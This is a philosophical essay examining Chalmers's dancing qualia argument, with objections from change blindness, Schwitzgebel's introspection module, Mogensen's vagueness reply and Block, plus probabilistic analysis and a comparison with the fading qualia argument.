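A defender can add that people who miss an ordinary change can still find it. An experimenter can help by removing the blank screen, naming the object or putting the two pictures side by side. Observers can also find changes on their own. In a pilot study by Simons and colleagues, one woman realized that the slow changes weren't catching her attention, so she began to study each picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them at the end to compare. None of these methods would work with the flip, because there would be no difference in memories or signals to find.

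In change blindness experiments, people miss changes they could have noticed, while Chalmers's opponent has to accept a change that the person can't notice under any conditions. This makes change blindness a poor precedent for the switch between circuits. People miss ordinary changes because their attention is elsewhere, the signal from the change is lost among others, or they don't keep enough of what they saw. Each explanation refers to how the brain processes information, which the switch doesn't change.

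Whether an undetectable change is more absurd than an undetected one is a separate question. A critic may find it unsurprising that people can't detect a change when the situation has removed every means of detecting it.

### Experience that nobody is attending to

Chalmers accepts that his argument leaves a loophole for unattended experience. Suppose a red patch is at the edge of someone's visual field while they are attending to something else. If the switch turned their experience of the patch green, they might well not notice, and on the rich view something similar happens to people in ordinary experiments. An opponent could therefore say that experience depends only on organization when a person is attending to it, and partly on material when they are not.

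On the opponent's view, the green experience would presumably flip back to red when the person then attended to the patch. Chalmers calls this position "theoretically unsatisfying in the extreme", because the same kind of experience would depend on different things as the person's attention shifted.

How much the loophole covers depends on whether the rich or the sparse view is right. On the sparse view, there is little or no experience without attention, so there is little for the switch to invert. On the rich view, people experience most of a scene without attending to it, so the loophole covers most of their visual experience at any given time. Chalmers's argument would then depend heavily on his reply, which appeals to simplicity, as does his reply to the possibility of very small inversions. The appeal is reasonable, since attending to a patch doesn't seem like something that should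 make the circuit's material irrelevant to how the patch is experienced. But the switch directly supports the principle only for attended experience, and extending it to the rest relies on simplicity.

The oddity is also a problem only for an opponent who agrees that attended experience can't flip. Someone who thinks all experience depends partly on material can treat attended and unattended experience alike, but must then accept that the apple's colour can change without the person noticing, even at the centre of attention.

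### Why full attention would not reveal the flip

This opponent can question why Chalmers mentions attention at all. Attention is, at least in large part, a brain process that selects some signals and gives them more influence on memory, judgement and action. Chalmers's two circuits are functional isomorphs, so this process runs the same way before and after the switch.

A simple model can show why this matters. Let d be the difference between the signal the rest of the brain is receiving about a colour and its record of the earlier signal. Let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that attention gives to this difference, and let θ be the threshold for noticing. The person notices a change if:

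w × d > θ

Suppose that θ is 2 and an ordinary change, such as a car turning from red to green, gives d = 10. If the person is attending elsewhere and w is 0.1, the product w × d is 1, which is below θ, and they miss the change. If a cue directs their attention to the car and w rises to 0.9, the product is 9 and they notice it. When someone throws Chalmers's switch, d is 0 because the silicon circuit sends the same signals the neural circuit would have sent, so the product is 0 whatever the value of w.

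Rensink and colleagues distinguish attention drawn to an object by a sudden movement from attention a person directs there deliberately. Neither would help a person notice the flip. The flip can't distract them, so it can't draw their attention to the apple. Directing attention there deliberately only raises w, which makes no difference when d is 0.

The opponent can conclude that ordinary experience gives us no reason to think full attention would make the flip noticeable. We expect attentive people to notice changes because attention gives more weight to existing differences in the signals. When the signals do not differ, attention does not improve a person's chance of noticing.

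Even if attention is more than this process, and attending to a colour makes us directly aware of its quality, that awareness wouldn't lead the person to judge that the colour had changed. The same is true of thoughts that contain the experience.

Chalmers could answer that he mentions attention because it rules out the usual explanation for missing a change, not because it would help the person detect the flip. When a pedestrian doesn't notice that a different man is asking for directions, we can say that the pedestrian never took in the man's features. We can't say this about someone concentrating on the colour of an apple while their experience of it turns from red to blue. This answer seems right, but it means that the implausibility of the flip has to come from how strange it would be for someone to be so wrong about an experience at the centre of their attention, rather than from what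 we know about how attentive people detect changes.

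## Judging whether an unnoticeable change is absurd

Step 9 relies on the noticing principle, Chalmers's claim that a rational person who is paying attention should be able to notice a significant change in their experience. If the laws of nature guarantee this, the flip can't happen, and the supposition in step 1 must be false.

Chalmers calls a failure of the principle implausible, but he grants that the flip is logically possible, though "only just". A philosopher could go further and say that subjects can, by definition, notice differences in their qualia, so an unnoticeable flip is as contradictory as a married bachelor. Chalmers mentions this view but calls it controversial and doesn't rely on it.

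Chalmers accepts the principle on the basis of observation. As Mogensen points out, Chalmers treats it as an empirical regularity that sensible, undistracted people can generally judge their own experience correctly. If they could miss large changes, Chalmers says, consciousness and cognition would be "tied together by only the most slender of threads".

But in all the observations behind this regularity, such as someone noticing that a headache has stopped or a singer has gone flat, the signals in the person's brain changed along with the experience. These cases support the narrow claim that attentive people can notice a significant change in experience when the signals also change. They are equally consistent with the broad claim that attentive people can notice any significant change in experience, but only the broad claim rules out an unnoticed change in experience when the switch is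 flipped, because the flip leaves the signals the same.

More observations of this kind could not support the broad claim, because we would have no record of flips that preserve functional organization whether or not they happened.

Chalmers can reply that every generalization goes beyond the cases that support it, and that the broad claim is simpler. This is often a good reply, but the restriction in the narrow claim isn't arbitrary. If a smoke alarm has gone off at every fire in a house for twenty years, we have good reason to trust it, but not to expect it to detect smoke sealed behind a wall. Likewise, the narrow claim covers only cases in which a brain has something to detect.

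### An introspection module that receives the same signals

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the switch is just the sort of case in which we should expect people to be wrong about their experience. He imagines that the brain has an introspection module that sends queries to other regions, such as whether a red experience is occurring in the visual areas, and bases its judgements on the replies. The engineer replaces the part of the brain responsible for red with silicon and leaves the module alone. By supposition, the silicon produces a different experience, but it sends the module exactly the reply that the neurons would have sent, so the module still judges "red".

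He compares this with seeing a tree. Someone looks at a green tree 50 feet away in good light and correctly judges that it is green. Then someone else replaces it with a red tree and adds a device that converts the red light into green light before it reaches the viewer. The viewer will judge that the red tree is green, however good their eyesight is.

Schwitzgebel has also compared the switch with the sceptical story of a brain in a vat. A computer feeds the brain the signals it would receive from a body walking through a wood, so the person believes there are trees around. We don't find this mistake absurd, because the brain's input is the same as it would be in a real wood, though its cause is different. The switch similarly keeps the input to introspection the same while changing the experience.

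Chalmers can accept much of this. He says in step 7 that the person would form no new judgement, and the module illustrates why. The module shows what would happen if silicon produced a different experience, but it gives us no reason to think that silicon would. Schwitzgebel objects to Chalmers's next inference, that the missed change is too strange to believe in. Schwitzgebel thinks that a mistake with such a simple explanation isn't very strange.

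The best answer for Chalmers is that the explanation treats an experience like a tree. A tree is separate from the person looking at it, so an engineer can put a device between them, and the viewer could discover the trick by walking around the device. But someone having a blue experience doesn't seem to be at any distance from it. If blue fills the centre of their attention, it is hard to see where a device could go that would hide it from them. On this answer, a person can be fooled about a tree because they know it only through its effects, whereas they have the experience itself.

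In Schwitzgebel's second model, what someone experiences depends on what the introspection module itself represents, so when it represents red, the person necessarily experiences red. To make the experience flip, the engineer has to build a silicon copy of that module. By supposition, the two modules give rise to different experiences, although they represent the colour in the same functional way and exchange the same signals with the rest of the brain. Throwing the switch therefore changes the person's experience, but the person has no concept or memory that could register the difference.

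Schwitzgebel says that an unnoticeable change is "not obviously absurd" because something like it may happen in ordinary life. Someone might see a particular shade of maroon, blink, and then experience a slightly different shade without noticing, because their concepts and memory for colour aren't that precise. He acknowledges that the change from red to green is much larger and that imprecision isn't why it goes unnoticed. But he thinks the explanation is basically the same, since in both cases the person has no concept or memory suited to tracking the difference.

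The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Two shades of maroon can look the same to someone who sees one after the other, while a third shade looks different from only one of them. The person can then detect the small difference indirectly. After the switch, no third colour would help, because the silicon circuit responds to every colour as the neural one did. The person also has good concepts of red and green and uses them successfully every day. These concepts fail to detect the change only because they respond to signals, which haven't changed.

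The second model also raises a problem for the opponent. If the quality of an experience can change while the judgement about it stays the same, the quality presumably doesn't produce the judgement in ordinary people either. The opponent then has to explain why people are usually right when they judge that a colour has stayed the same. Chalmers has a simple explanation, because if organization determines both the experience and the judgement, the judgement can't stop matching the experience.

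The opponent can also explain why our experiences match our judgements. If a law of nature connects a certain kind of neural activity with red experience, then anyone whose brain consists of neurons will have experiences that match their judgements. The two explanations give the same result for every person who has ever lived, and differ only for people with silicon circuits. Chalmers's law is simpler because it doesn't mention neurons. Schwitzgebel grants that it is more elegant to treat everyone alike, but replies that the argument is meant for people who suspect nature might be inelegant on this point. He thinks the burden is on Chalmers to show that no mixture of the two models, applied to a more realistic account of introspection, would give us reason to distrust it.

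That seems fair, because Chalmers wants to persuade someone who is undecided. The module weakens the idea that our everyday success in noticing changes is evidence against the flip, but it doesn't make the flip likely. An undecided person may still feel that it would be very odd to be wrong about a colour in plain view.

Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that consciousness doesn't require human materials, but for a different reason. In his book manuscript *AI and Consciousness*, he argues that it would be suspiciously lucky if, among all the species in the universe that plan and cooperate as richly as we do, only those with our fine biological details were conscious. He adds that it doesn't follow that silicon chips in particular can be conscious. The argument also doesn't bear on inverted qualia, since an alien could be conscious and experience blue where we experience red.

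### Whether our experience might be dancing already

Chalmers also defends the noticing principle by pointing out that the molecules in our brains change constantly. He expects evolution to have kept the brain's functional properties stable despite this, since they affect how an animal behaves. But there was no selection pressure to keep the other properties constant. If experience depends on those too, our experiences of colour may be changing all the time without our noticing.

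We normally dismiss this idea because we think we would notice. Chalmers points out that an opponent who accepts an unnoticed flip can no longer give that reason. He sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should affect experience if a change from one arrangement of molecules to another doesn't, and concludes that the only principled place to draw the line is functional organization.

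Most people don't worry that they are brains in vats, even though they couldn't detect it, because they have no reason to think anyone has put them in one. If experience depends on molecular details, an opponent of Chalmers can't dismiss constant dancing in the same way, because those details really are changing, which is a reason to expect it. So the opponent needs to say which physical details matter.

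The obvious answer for the critic is to draw the line between kinds of material. Replacing one of a neuron's molecules with another of the same kind leaves a neuron, but replacing the neuron with a chip does not. Mogensen describes a biological theory that would support this answer, on which consciousness essentially is a certain functional organization of neural tissue, in the way that water is the liquid phase of H₂O. A liquid made of some other molecule wouldn't be water even if it were transparent and drinkable, but a glass of water stays water when its molecules swap places.

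How much dancing the critic has to accept depends on which physical features affect experience:

| What experience depends on, besides organization | As molecules change in a healthy brain | When someone throws the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Every molecular detail | Experience changes constantly | Experience changes |
| A feature that varies among healthy neurons | Experience changes whenever the feature does | Experience may change |
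| A feature that all neurons share and silicon lacks | Experience stays the same | Experience changes |
| Nothing | Experience stays the same | Experience stays the same |

The third row describes the kind of feature the critic needs, so Chalmers is wrong that organization is the only principled place to draw the line. The use of ions is one feature that would fit. Electrical signals in neurons depend on the movement of ions, which are charged atoms and molecules, while signals in a chip depend on the movement of electrons. Neurons go on using ions however often their individual molecules are replaced.

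Still, the critic has to give a reason for believing the third row and not the second. They can't say that we would notice if our colours kept changing. They also can't say that evolution kept the feature constant because it was useful, since a functional isomorph lacks the feature and still reproduces everything that matters to behaviour. The critic could say that neurons share the feature because of how cells work, as may be true of ions. But they would still need a reason to think that ions matter to how red looks. Without one, they can only say that it would be simpler if experience didn't vary from neuron to neuron, and Chalmers can reply that it would be simpler still if it didn't vary between neurons and silicon.

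The third row also fits absent qualia better than inverted qualia. It is fairly easy to imagine that experience requires ions, so that a circuit without them contributes none. Inversion would require the same pattern of activity to produce red with ions and blue with electrons. In ordinary people, the difference between red and blue would depend on which neurons were active, but changing the material would change which color a pattern produced. Such a law is possible but less natural.

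The noticing principle isn't a complete defence against constant dancing for Chalmers either. Under that principle, attentive people can notice a significant change, but the experiments on slow colour changes suggest that people can miss one that takes only 12 seconds. If changes in the brain's molecules shifted someone's colours from red to blue over several years, no two neighbouring moments would be noticeably different, and their colour memories might shift too. To rule this out, Chalmers needs the principle of organizational invariance itself, or the same appeal to simplicity that his critic makes. The worry is therefore a drawback of accepting the flip, but a critic who draws the line between kinds of material can accept it.

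### What the subject's report would show

Chalmers predicts that if the experiment were run on him, he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced that organization determines experience. He says that this wouldn't be proof, but that the evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute".

But his opponent predicts the same report, because a functional isomorph must produce it whatever the silicon does to the subject's experience. *AI and Consciousness* makes this point about the related scenario in which chips gradually replace every neuron.

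Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the result precise. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is undecided and gives the principle of organizational invariance a probability of 0.5. Both hypotheses give the report "no change" a probability of 1, assuming that the circuit is a true isomorph. The probability after hearing the report is then:

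(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

So the report shouldn't change their minds. Reports from a thousand subjects shouldn't either, because each would be equally likely under both hypotheses. Chalmers is wrong to treat such reports as evidence about experience, though his argument doesn't depend on them.

The subject's growing conviction doesn't help either. Chalmers' conviction would grow whether his experience stayed red or changed, because it depends on the same processing as his reports. Perhaps a person whose experience stayed red has better evidence than one whose experience flipped, just as someone looking at real trees may have better evidence than a brain in a vat. But the subject would think and say the same things in both cases, so he couldn't use this evidence to tell which case he was in.

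We could still learn something about the engineering from the subject's report, because it isn't obvious that anyone could build a silicon circuit that does everything a neural circuit does. *AI and Consciousness* describes the philosopher Rosa Cao's doubts. The timing of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its branches, and small differences in timing can have large consequences. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside. Chemicals in the blood also matter, and many changes build up inside a cell without making it fire straight away. Anything that reproduced all these effects might have to be another neuron. Searle also raised the possibility that replacing someone's neurons with silicon would slowly paralyse them.

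If the subject carried on normally, that would count against these doubts. Suppose an engineer gives the circuit a 70 percent chance of being a true duplicate, and thinks the subject would fail to notice a faulty circuit 30 percent of the time. The chance that the subject reports no change is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. After that report, the engineer should raise the probability that the circuit is a duplicate to 0.7 / 0.79, or about 0.89. If the subject reported a change, both sides would conclude that the circuit was faulty.

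### How far the argument should move belief

The experiment can't do the work of step 9, so the argument moves people only as far as they find unnoticeable flips hard to believe. Probabilities can show how far that is. Let F be the claim that the principle of organizational invariance is false, U the claim that the laws of nature allow unnoticeable flips, and C the claim that some step in the construction fails, so that U would not follow from F. If F is true, then either the construction works and U is true, or it fails and C is true. So the probability of F can't be higher than the probability that at least one of the other two is true:

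P(F) ≤ P(U) + P(C)

The numbers below are invented to show how this limit behaves.

| Credence that unnoticeable flips are possible | Credence that a construction step fails | Highest consistent credence that invariance is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Suppose two people both start with a credence of 0.5 that invariance is false. The first finds the flip nearly incredible and gives it 0.05. To be consistent, they have to lower their credence that invariance is false to 0.25 or less. The second is impressed by Schwitzgebel's module and gives the flip 0.40. Their limit is 0.60, so they can keep their credence at 0.5.

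P(F) also can't be lower than P(U), because if an organization-preserving switch can change someone's experience, then two systems with the same organization can have different experiences, and invariance is false. The first person's credence that invariance is false has to be between 0.05 and 0.25, and the second person's between 0.40 and 0.60.

This means that nobody can judge the flip without also taking a position on invariance. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 that invariance is false, and gives the construction a 0.20 chance of failing, is committed to a credence of at least 0.30 that unnoticeable flips are possible, even if they have never thought about switches. When they consider the thought experiment, they may find 0.30 far too high and lower their credence that invariance is false, or they may decide that flips are less incredible than they seemed. The inequality doesn't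 determine which response is right.

Chalmers expects people to be surer that the flip is impossible than that a silicon brain couldn't have different colour experiences. This is reasonable for many people, who resist the idea of an apple changing colour unnoticed more than the idea of a silicon brain with different colours. But if their resistance comes only from their experience of noticing ordinary changes, it supports the narrow claim about noticing and doesn't justify putting the flip as low as 0.05. Someone who finds the flip incredible because they already believe that organization determines experience can consistently choose 0.05, but the argument then gives them no new reason for that belief.

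The credence that a construction step fails matters just as much. The construction fails if any one of its steps does, so small doubts add up. Five doubts of 0.04 each would be enough for the 0.20 in the table. They might include doubts about whether the same person survives the switch and whether a system's present makeup is enough to determine its experience. Schwitzgebel raises another, that a brain with a switch and two parallel circuits isn't organized quite like an ordinary brain, so installing the backup might itself alter the person's experience. He sets it aside as a quibble.

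Not every doubt about the construction makes it easier to believe that invariance is false, however. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel names Cao, Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who argue that a strict silicon duplicate of a brain is probably impossible. If they are right, there is no silicon isomorph whose experience could differ from ours, so this doubt shouldn't be part of the 0.20 unless someone thinks that invariance might fail for isomorphs of some other kind. A more exact limit counts only the cases in which a step fails and invariance is also false:

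P(F) ≤ P(U) + P(F and C)

If half of the 0.20 came from doubts like Cao's that any isomorph made of a different material exists, the first person's limit would fall from 0.25 to 0.15. The limit would be lower because fewer systems counted as isomorphs, so that person would have no more reason to expect an actual silicon machine to see red.

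## How the argument differs from the fading qualia argument

Several doubts about the construction concern the switch and the requirement that a person survive it. Chalmers's other argument for the principle of organizational invariance, the fading qualia argument, has neither. It starts from the same series of part-neural, part-silicon brains, but it concerns what experience is like in the middle of the series.

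### A spectator halfway to silicon

Chalmers supposes that a silicon isomorph, Robot, has no experience. The original person, whom Mogensen calls Dave, is at a basketball game with shouting fans, players in bright red and yellow uniforms, and a throbbing headache. Robot takes in the same scene and says the same things about it. A series of part-silicon brains connects the two, each with one more neuron replaced than the last. Experience has to end somewhere along the series, either suddenly or gradually.

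If experience ends suddenly, replacing a single neuron can remove a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers objects that the laws of nature would then contain a discontinuity unlike any we know of, at an arbitrary point. If an engineer replaced that neuron bit by bit, changing a few molecules would end the experience.

If experience ends gradually, there is someone like Joe halfway along the series. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red, but he experiences a faint pink. He claims to see many subtly different shades that are the same in his experience. He may complain about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble, or about a throbbing headache when he feels only the mildest twinge. Joe is conscious and reasons as well as Dave does, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he concludes that experience doesn't fade along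 the series and that Robot is conscious.

Experience fades in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep, but the person's brain also starts working differently, so they don't go on believing that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe's brain, by contrast, functions in the same way as Dave's.

### A lasting error and a missed change

Both arguments end with a conscious, rational subject who is wrong about their own experience, but the subjects make different mistakes.

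| | Fading qualia | Dancing qualia |
|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | A series of different beings | One person, before and after a switch |
| The mistake | Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now | The person misses a change |
| Difference in material | About half the brain, between Dave and Joe | At most about a tenth, between neighbours |
| What it could rule out | Absent qualia | Absent and inverted qualia |
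| Must one person survive a replacement? | No | Yes |

The fading argument doesn't require Joe to have once been Dave. If an engineer had built Joe from scratch, he would still be wrong about his experience of the uniforms. So the objection that the switch might replace one subject with another doesn't apply to him. The fading argument also applies to isomorphs that have never shared a part with anyone, without the bridging premise that the dancing argument needs. It relies instead on the assumption that experience can't differ abruptly between two beings with almost the same makeup.

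Chalmers notes that the fading argument can also deal with some differences in history. For example, someone might suggest that a brain that came together by accident would have no experience, even if it were physically just like Dave's. We could imagine a series of beings between the two whose brains had more and more accidental origins, and one of these beings would be in Joe's position. But neither argument can rule out that a different history would turn red experiences green without removing experience, because switching circuits can't change the past and the fading argument doesn't apply to inversion.

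The fading argument is sometimes told as a story about one person. In a version on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga, someone replaces your neurons one by one while you go on judging that nothing has changed. This version is easier to resist, because people miss slow changes in ordinary life. Joe's mistake is stranger because he could avoid it without remembering or comparing anything.

In one respect, however, the dancing argument is stronger. If a thought can contain the experience it is about, as Chalmers believes, Joe's thought "my experience is like this" contains faint pink and is true. The fading argument then can't assume that all of Joe's judgements are the same as Dave's. Vacchablogga suggests a weaker premise, that a person's functional states determine their judgements about whether their experience has changed. The dancing argument needs only this premise, but the premise doesn't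 apply to a Joe who was built that morning, because he has no earlier experience to compare with his present one.

### Why inversion escapes the fading argument

Suppose Robot is conscious but has blue experiences where Dave has red ones. The beings between them might then have intermediate experiences. Chalmers sees no problem with this, because those beings could all be right about their experiences, including when they say that two shades look different or that a colour is intense.

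One way to make this precise is to let h(x) be the experience a being in the series has when Dave has experience x. The being makes the same judgements as Dave. So if x and y are different and Dave says so, the being says so too, and is right only if:

h(x) ≠ h(y)

Inversion can keep this condition true at every stage. If the hues are arranged in a symmetrical circle that turns by 18 degrees at each of ten stages, every hue ends up in the place of its opposite, and no two different hues become the same at any stage.

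As experience fades, the condition can't stay true all the way to Robot, because Robot has no experiences that could differ. Suppose Dave can distinguish 100 shades of red in a row from light to dark, and Joe has only ten different experiences to cover them, in the same order. Dave correctly judges that the shades in each of the 99 neighbouring pairs look different. Joe makes the same 99 judgements, but only 9 are true.

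These lost distinctions are better evidence of a mistake than the faintness of Joe's colours. If he has always had faint experiences, "bright" might mean "as intense as my experiences get" to him, and he would be using the word correctly, just as an inverted person uses "red" correctly. But a change in the meaning of a word can't make two shades look different to Joe if they look the same. Chalmers also argues that the distinctions have to disappear gradually. If they all lasted until the final moment and then vanished together, experience would again end suddenly.

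A being with inverted qualia needn't be wrong about anything, so Chalmers has to find the mistake in the change from one experience to the other. He therefore needs the switch to argue against inverted qualia, but not to argue against absent qualia.

### Switching between vivid and faint

The switching argument also works against absent qualia. If experience fades between Dave and Robot, two neighbours in the series have noticeably different experiences, one vivid and the other faint. With a switch between their circuits, one person's experience would go "from vivid to tepid and back", in Chalmers's words, without the person noticing. Whenever the silicon circuit was in use, the person would also, like Joe, wrongly describe faint experiences as vivid.

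For this to work, both neighbours must be conscious. If experience ended suddenly, the switch would take the person from vivid experience to none. In the 1995 paper, Chalmers gives this as a reason to reject sudden endings, because a field of experience could then blink in and out of existence on demand. Mogensen doesn't think this is so strange. He cites researchers who propose that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. We should expect not to notice such gaps, because we would not be conscious during them. In the dancing argument, by contrast, the person stays conscious while their experience changes.

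So the switch adds little to the case against a sudden end of all experience, and Chalmers has to rely on his points about discontinuity and arbitrariness. Losing only one kind of experience would still be a problem for his opponent. If someone's visual experience vanished while their headache continued, they would still be conscious and could notice the loss.

Mogensen also discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) to make a sudden ending respectable. In their model, H measures how vivid an experience is, L depends on how many neurons are active, and H changes over time at the rate:

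LH + H³ − H⁵

Vivid experience is stable as long as L is at least −0.25. At that value vividness, H, is about 0.71, and if L falls further, H drops to zero. Mogensen objects that no reason is given to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value as it drops, so this isn't the discontinuity Chalmers had in mind.

If changing the circuit's material changes L, the equation also has an odd consequence for a switch. Suppose that throwing the switch lowers L from −0.20 to −0.30, and vivid experience dies away. Throwing it back restores L to −0.20, but H = 0 is also stable there, so experience doesn't return. The person would have the same active neurons and the same organization as before, but no experience. An opponent who used this model would have to accept that experience depends on the past as well as on present makeup.

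### Mogensen's reply and what it means for the switch

In his own reply, Mogensen denies both that Joe has faint experiences and that experience has to end at a definite neuron. This reply is available to someone who thinks consciousness is essentially a pattern of activity in a brain. Replacing neurons with chips keeps Dave's pattern and changes only what carries it, so the pattern gradually becomes less clearly a pattern of *brain* activity. The word "brain" is vague, and with enough silicon there may be no fact about whether it applies.

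Mogensen compares Joe's case to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces of it with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of someone else. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. So he doesn't have a faint pink experience that he wrongly describes as bright red. Joe may wrongly say that he is definitely conscious, but Mogensen points out that no known regularity about people's judgements covers borderline cases of consciousness.

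Suppose a switch takes someone between two neighbouring cases, from 40 percent silicon to 50 percent. Suppose also that there are five acceptable ways of making "brain" precise, which allow a brain to be up to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent silicon. According to one theory of vagueness, a sentence is true only if it is true on all five.

| Most silicon a brain can have | Experience at 40% | Experience at 50% |
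|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None |
| 40% | Vivid | None |
| 50% | Vivid | Vivid |
| 60% | Vivid | Vivid |
| 70% | Vivid | Vivid |

In four of the five cases the switch changes nothing. In the fifth, vivid experience disappears altogether, so no one remains to notice the change. None of the five contains a conscious person whose experience goes from vivid to faint. Mogensen's reply to the fading argument, combined with his point about gaps, therefore also works against the argument from switching between vivid and faint experience.

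Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On this view, one neuron would mark the end of Dave's experience. Mogensen accepts this and compares it to writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter until it disappears, but the socks it describes never get paler. Similarly, an experience might keep representing the same bright colours as it weakens, until it is gone. He adds that since we mostly attend to what our experiences represent, it wouldn't be baffling to miss a weakening of the experience itself. This could explain why someone doesn't notice a switch between a robust experience of a red apple and a degraded one. It helps much less with a flip from red to blue, if the apple's apparent colour changes.

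The reply also depends on how the parts of experience are related. Suppose that the engineers replace all the neurons that process vision with silicon and leave the rest. If consciousness requires neurons, Joe's visual experience is presumably now gone, while his headache and the sound of the crowd remain. He would then be conscious but wouldn't have noticed that he was blind. If the engineers could switch between the neurons and the silicon, his sight would vanish and return while his headache continued, so the point about gaps wouldn't help.

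Mogensen answers that the parts of a conscious brain's activity are conscious only as parts of an overall pattern of brain activity, a view he calls neural holism. On this view, a silicon visual circuit can't remove only the person's visual experience. If the whole still counts as a brain, the person's entire experience survives, including what they see. An otherwise ordinary brain with one silicon circuit would presumably still count as a brain, so throwing the switch would leave the apple looking red. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a brain therefore has to allow that silicon can play a part in vivid visual experience, provided that enough neurons surround it.

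Mogensen regards holism as plausible but controversial. Chalmers accepts a version of it, which he defended with Tim Bayne in 2003, partly because it explains why everything a person experiences at one time belongs together. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory conflicts with holism, because it implies that activity confined to the back of the brain can be conscious on its own, though the person may be unable to report it. Mogensen argues that anyone who rejects holism for this reason should also doubt that healthy people can always judge their experience correctly. That doubt would affect the dancing argument too, though less clearly, since Chalmers's subject is attending to the apple and can easily report its colour.

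The reply doesn't help people who believe in inverted qualia. Mogensen's theorist thinks a different experience requires a different pattern of brain activity, and an isomorph keeps the original pattern. On this view, no isomorph has blue experiences in place of red ones, as Chalmers also says. They disagree only about whether an isomorph might have no experience.

Someone who thinks replacing neurons with silicon would change an experience of red to one of blue could still say that the brains in the middle of the series have no definite colour experience. But if colour experience depends on one small area of the brain, flipping the switch once changes that area from all neurons to all silicon. That skips the borderline cases, so on this view the experience would change from definitely red to definitely blue.

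### Whether Joe's mind is working properly

Chalmers has to explain why real patients who are badly wrong about their experience aren't counterexamples. People with Anton syndrome are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. He replies that their ways of forming beliefs are impaired, whereas Joe has no "functional pathology" and would seem perfectly sensible in conversation.

Ned Block objects to this in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), as Mogensen reports. If Joe's introspection tells him that faint experiences are vivid, his introspective processes are malfunctioning, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as Dave's because the two are isomorphs. Block answers that this begs the question against someone who thinks that the material matters, because it assumes that whether a process is healthy depends only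 on functional organization. Mogensen finds the objection understandable, but he thinks that something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

Block's objection also applies to the switch, with a stranger result. Before the switch is thrown, everyone agrees that the person's introspection is healthy. Afterwards the neurons responsible for it are the same and respond in the same way, but its judgements are now wrong. By Block's standard it has become pathological, and throwing the switch back would cure it. This isn't absurd, since a fuel gauge can be accurate with one tank and wrong with another without the gauge changing. But calling the person impaired adds nothing to the claim that their judgement is wrong. The objection shows only that Chalmers can't use the person's good health as independent evidence that the judgement is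 right.

Anton syndrome is a closer precedent for Joe than for the person with the switch, because it is a lasting error about present experience. Schwitzgebel has suggested a more ordinary precedent, the dispute between the rich and sparse views of experience. If the disagreement is real and people's experiences don't differ that much, at least one group of healthy people is badly wrong about how rich their experience is. This makes Joe somewhat more plausible. It gives less support to the idea that someone could watch an apple turn blue without noticing. The nearest precedent for that is change blindness.

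### Which argument Chalmers thinks is stronger

In 1995, Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was more convincing than the fading qualia argument, even against absent qualia alone. An opponent might accept fading qualia, he wrote, but dancing qualia are "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". His reasons were that the switch is immediate and that the person can't notice such a striking change.

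According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since changed his mind and now regards the fading qualia argument as the stronger of the two. Mogensen cites a note in Chalmers's *The Character of Consciousness* (2010) but doesn't say what led Chalmers to change his view.

One can hold the later view without giving up the thought that dancing qualia are harder to accept. Both arguments limit a consistent person's credence in the same way, by the sum of two other credences. Suppose that someone finds dancing qualia ten times harder to believe in than fading qualia, but also has more doubts about the construction that leads to them. The figures are again invented:

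| | Credence that the scenario is possible | Credence that the construction fails | Highest consistent credence in absent qualia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dancing | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

For this person, the fading argument is stronger against absent qualia. The worry that experience might end suddenly applies to both constructions and could account for the 0.05. The dancing argument also raises doubts about the person's survival and the bridging premise. Someone without those doubts would give both constructions 0.05, and the limit for the dancing argument would fall to 0.06.

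## Which theories of consciousness must reject a step

The dancing qualia argument leads to a view that Chalmers calls nonreductive functionalism. On this view, the right functional organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, but having an experience isn't the same as having that organization. Chalmers points out that the view is compatible with some forms of physicalism and some forms of property dualism, which treats experience as a non-physical property of physical systems.

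He gives two reasons why the argument can't show that the link is logically necessary. The first is that the flip seems coherent, however implausible it is. The second would remain even if someone proved that the flip was contradictory, because the proof would establish at most a conditional:

If one system with organization F has experience E, then every system with organization F has experience E.

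To conclude that every system with F has E, Chalmers needs both the conditional that if some system with F has E, then every system with F does, and the premise that some system with F has E. He knows the premise empirically, from his own case. The conditional could be logically necessary even if a world physically like ours but without any experience were possible, because it is true in any world where no system with F has E. An analytic functionalist, who defines experiences as functional states, would rule that world out, but Chalmers says that assuming this here would be circular.

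A theory must reject a step if it says that experience depends on something an isomorph can lack. Biological theories are the clearest case, and Pelczar distinguishes two of them. Block thinks that biology contributes something to experience besides any function it performs, so he has to reject the principle. Cao doesn't, because she thinks that biology matters because nothing else can perform the functions. Pelczar expects Block to deny step 7 by saying that the inorganic material allows a difference in what the person believes. Chalmers's reply to Searle's helpless patient applies here too. If Block can't answer it, he has to deny step 9 and accept that the change goes unnoticed.

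### Recurrent and feedforward circuits

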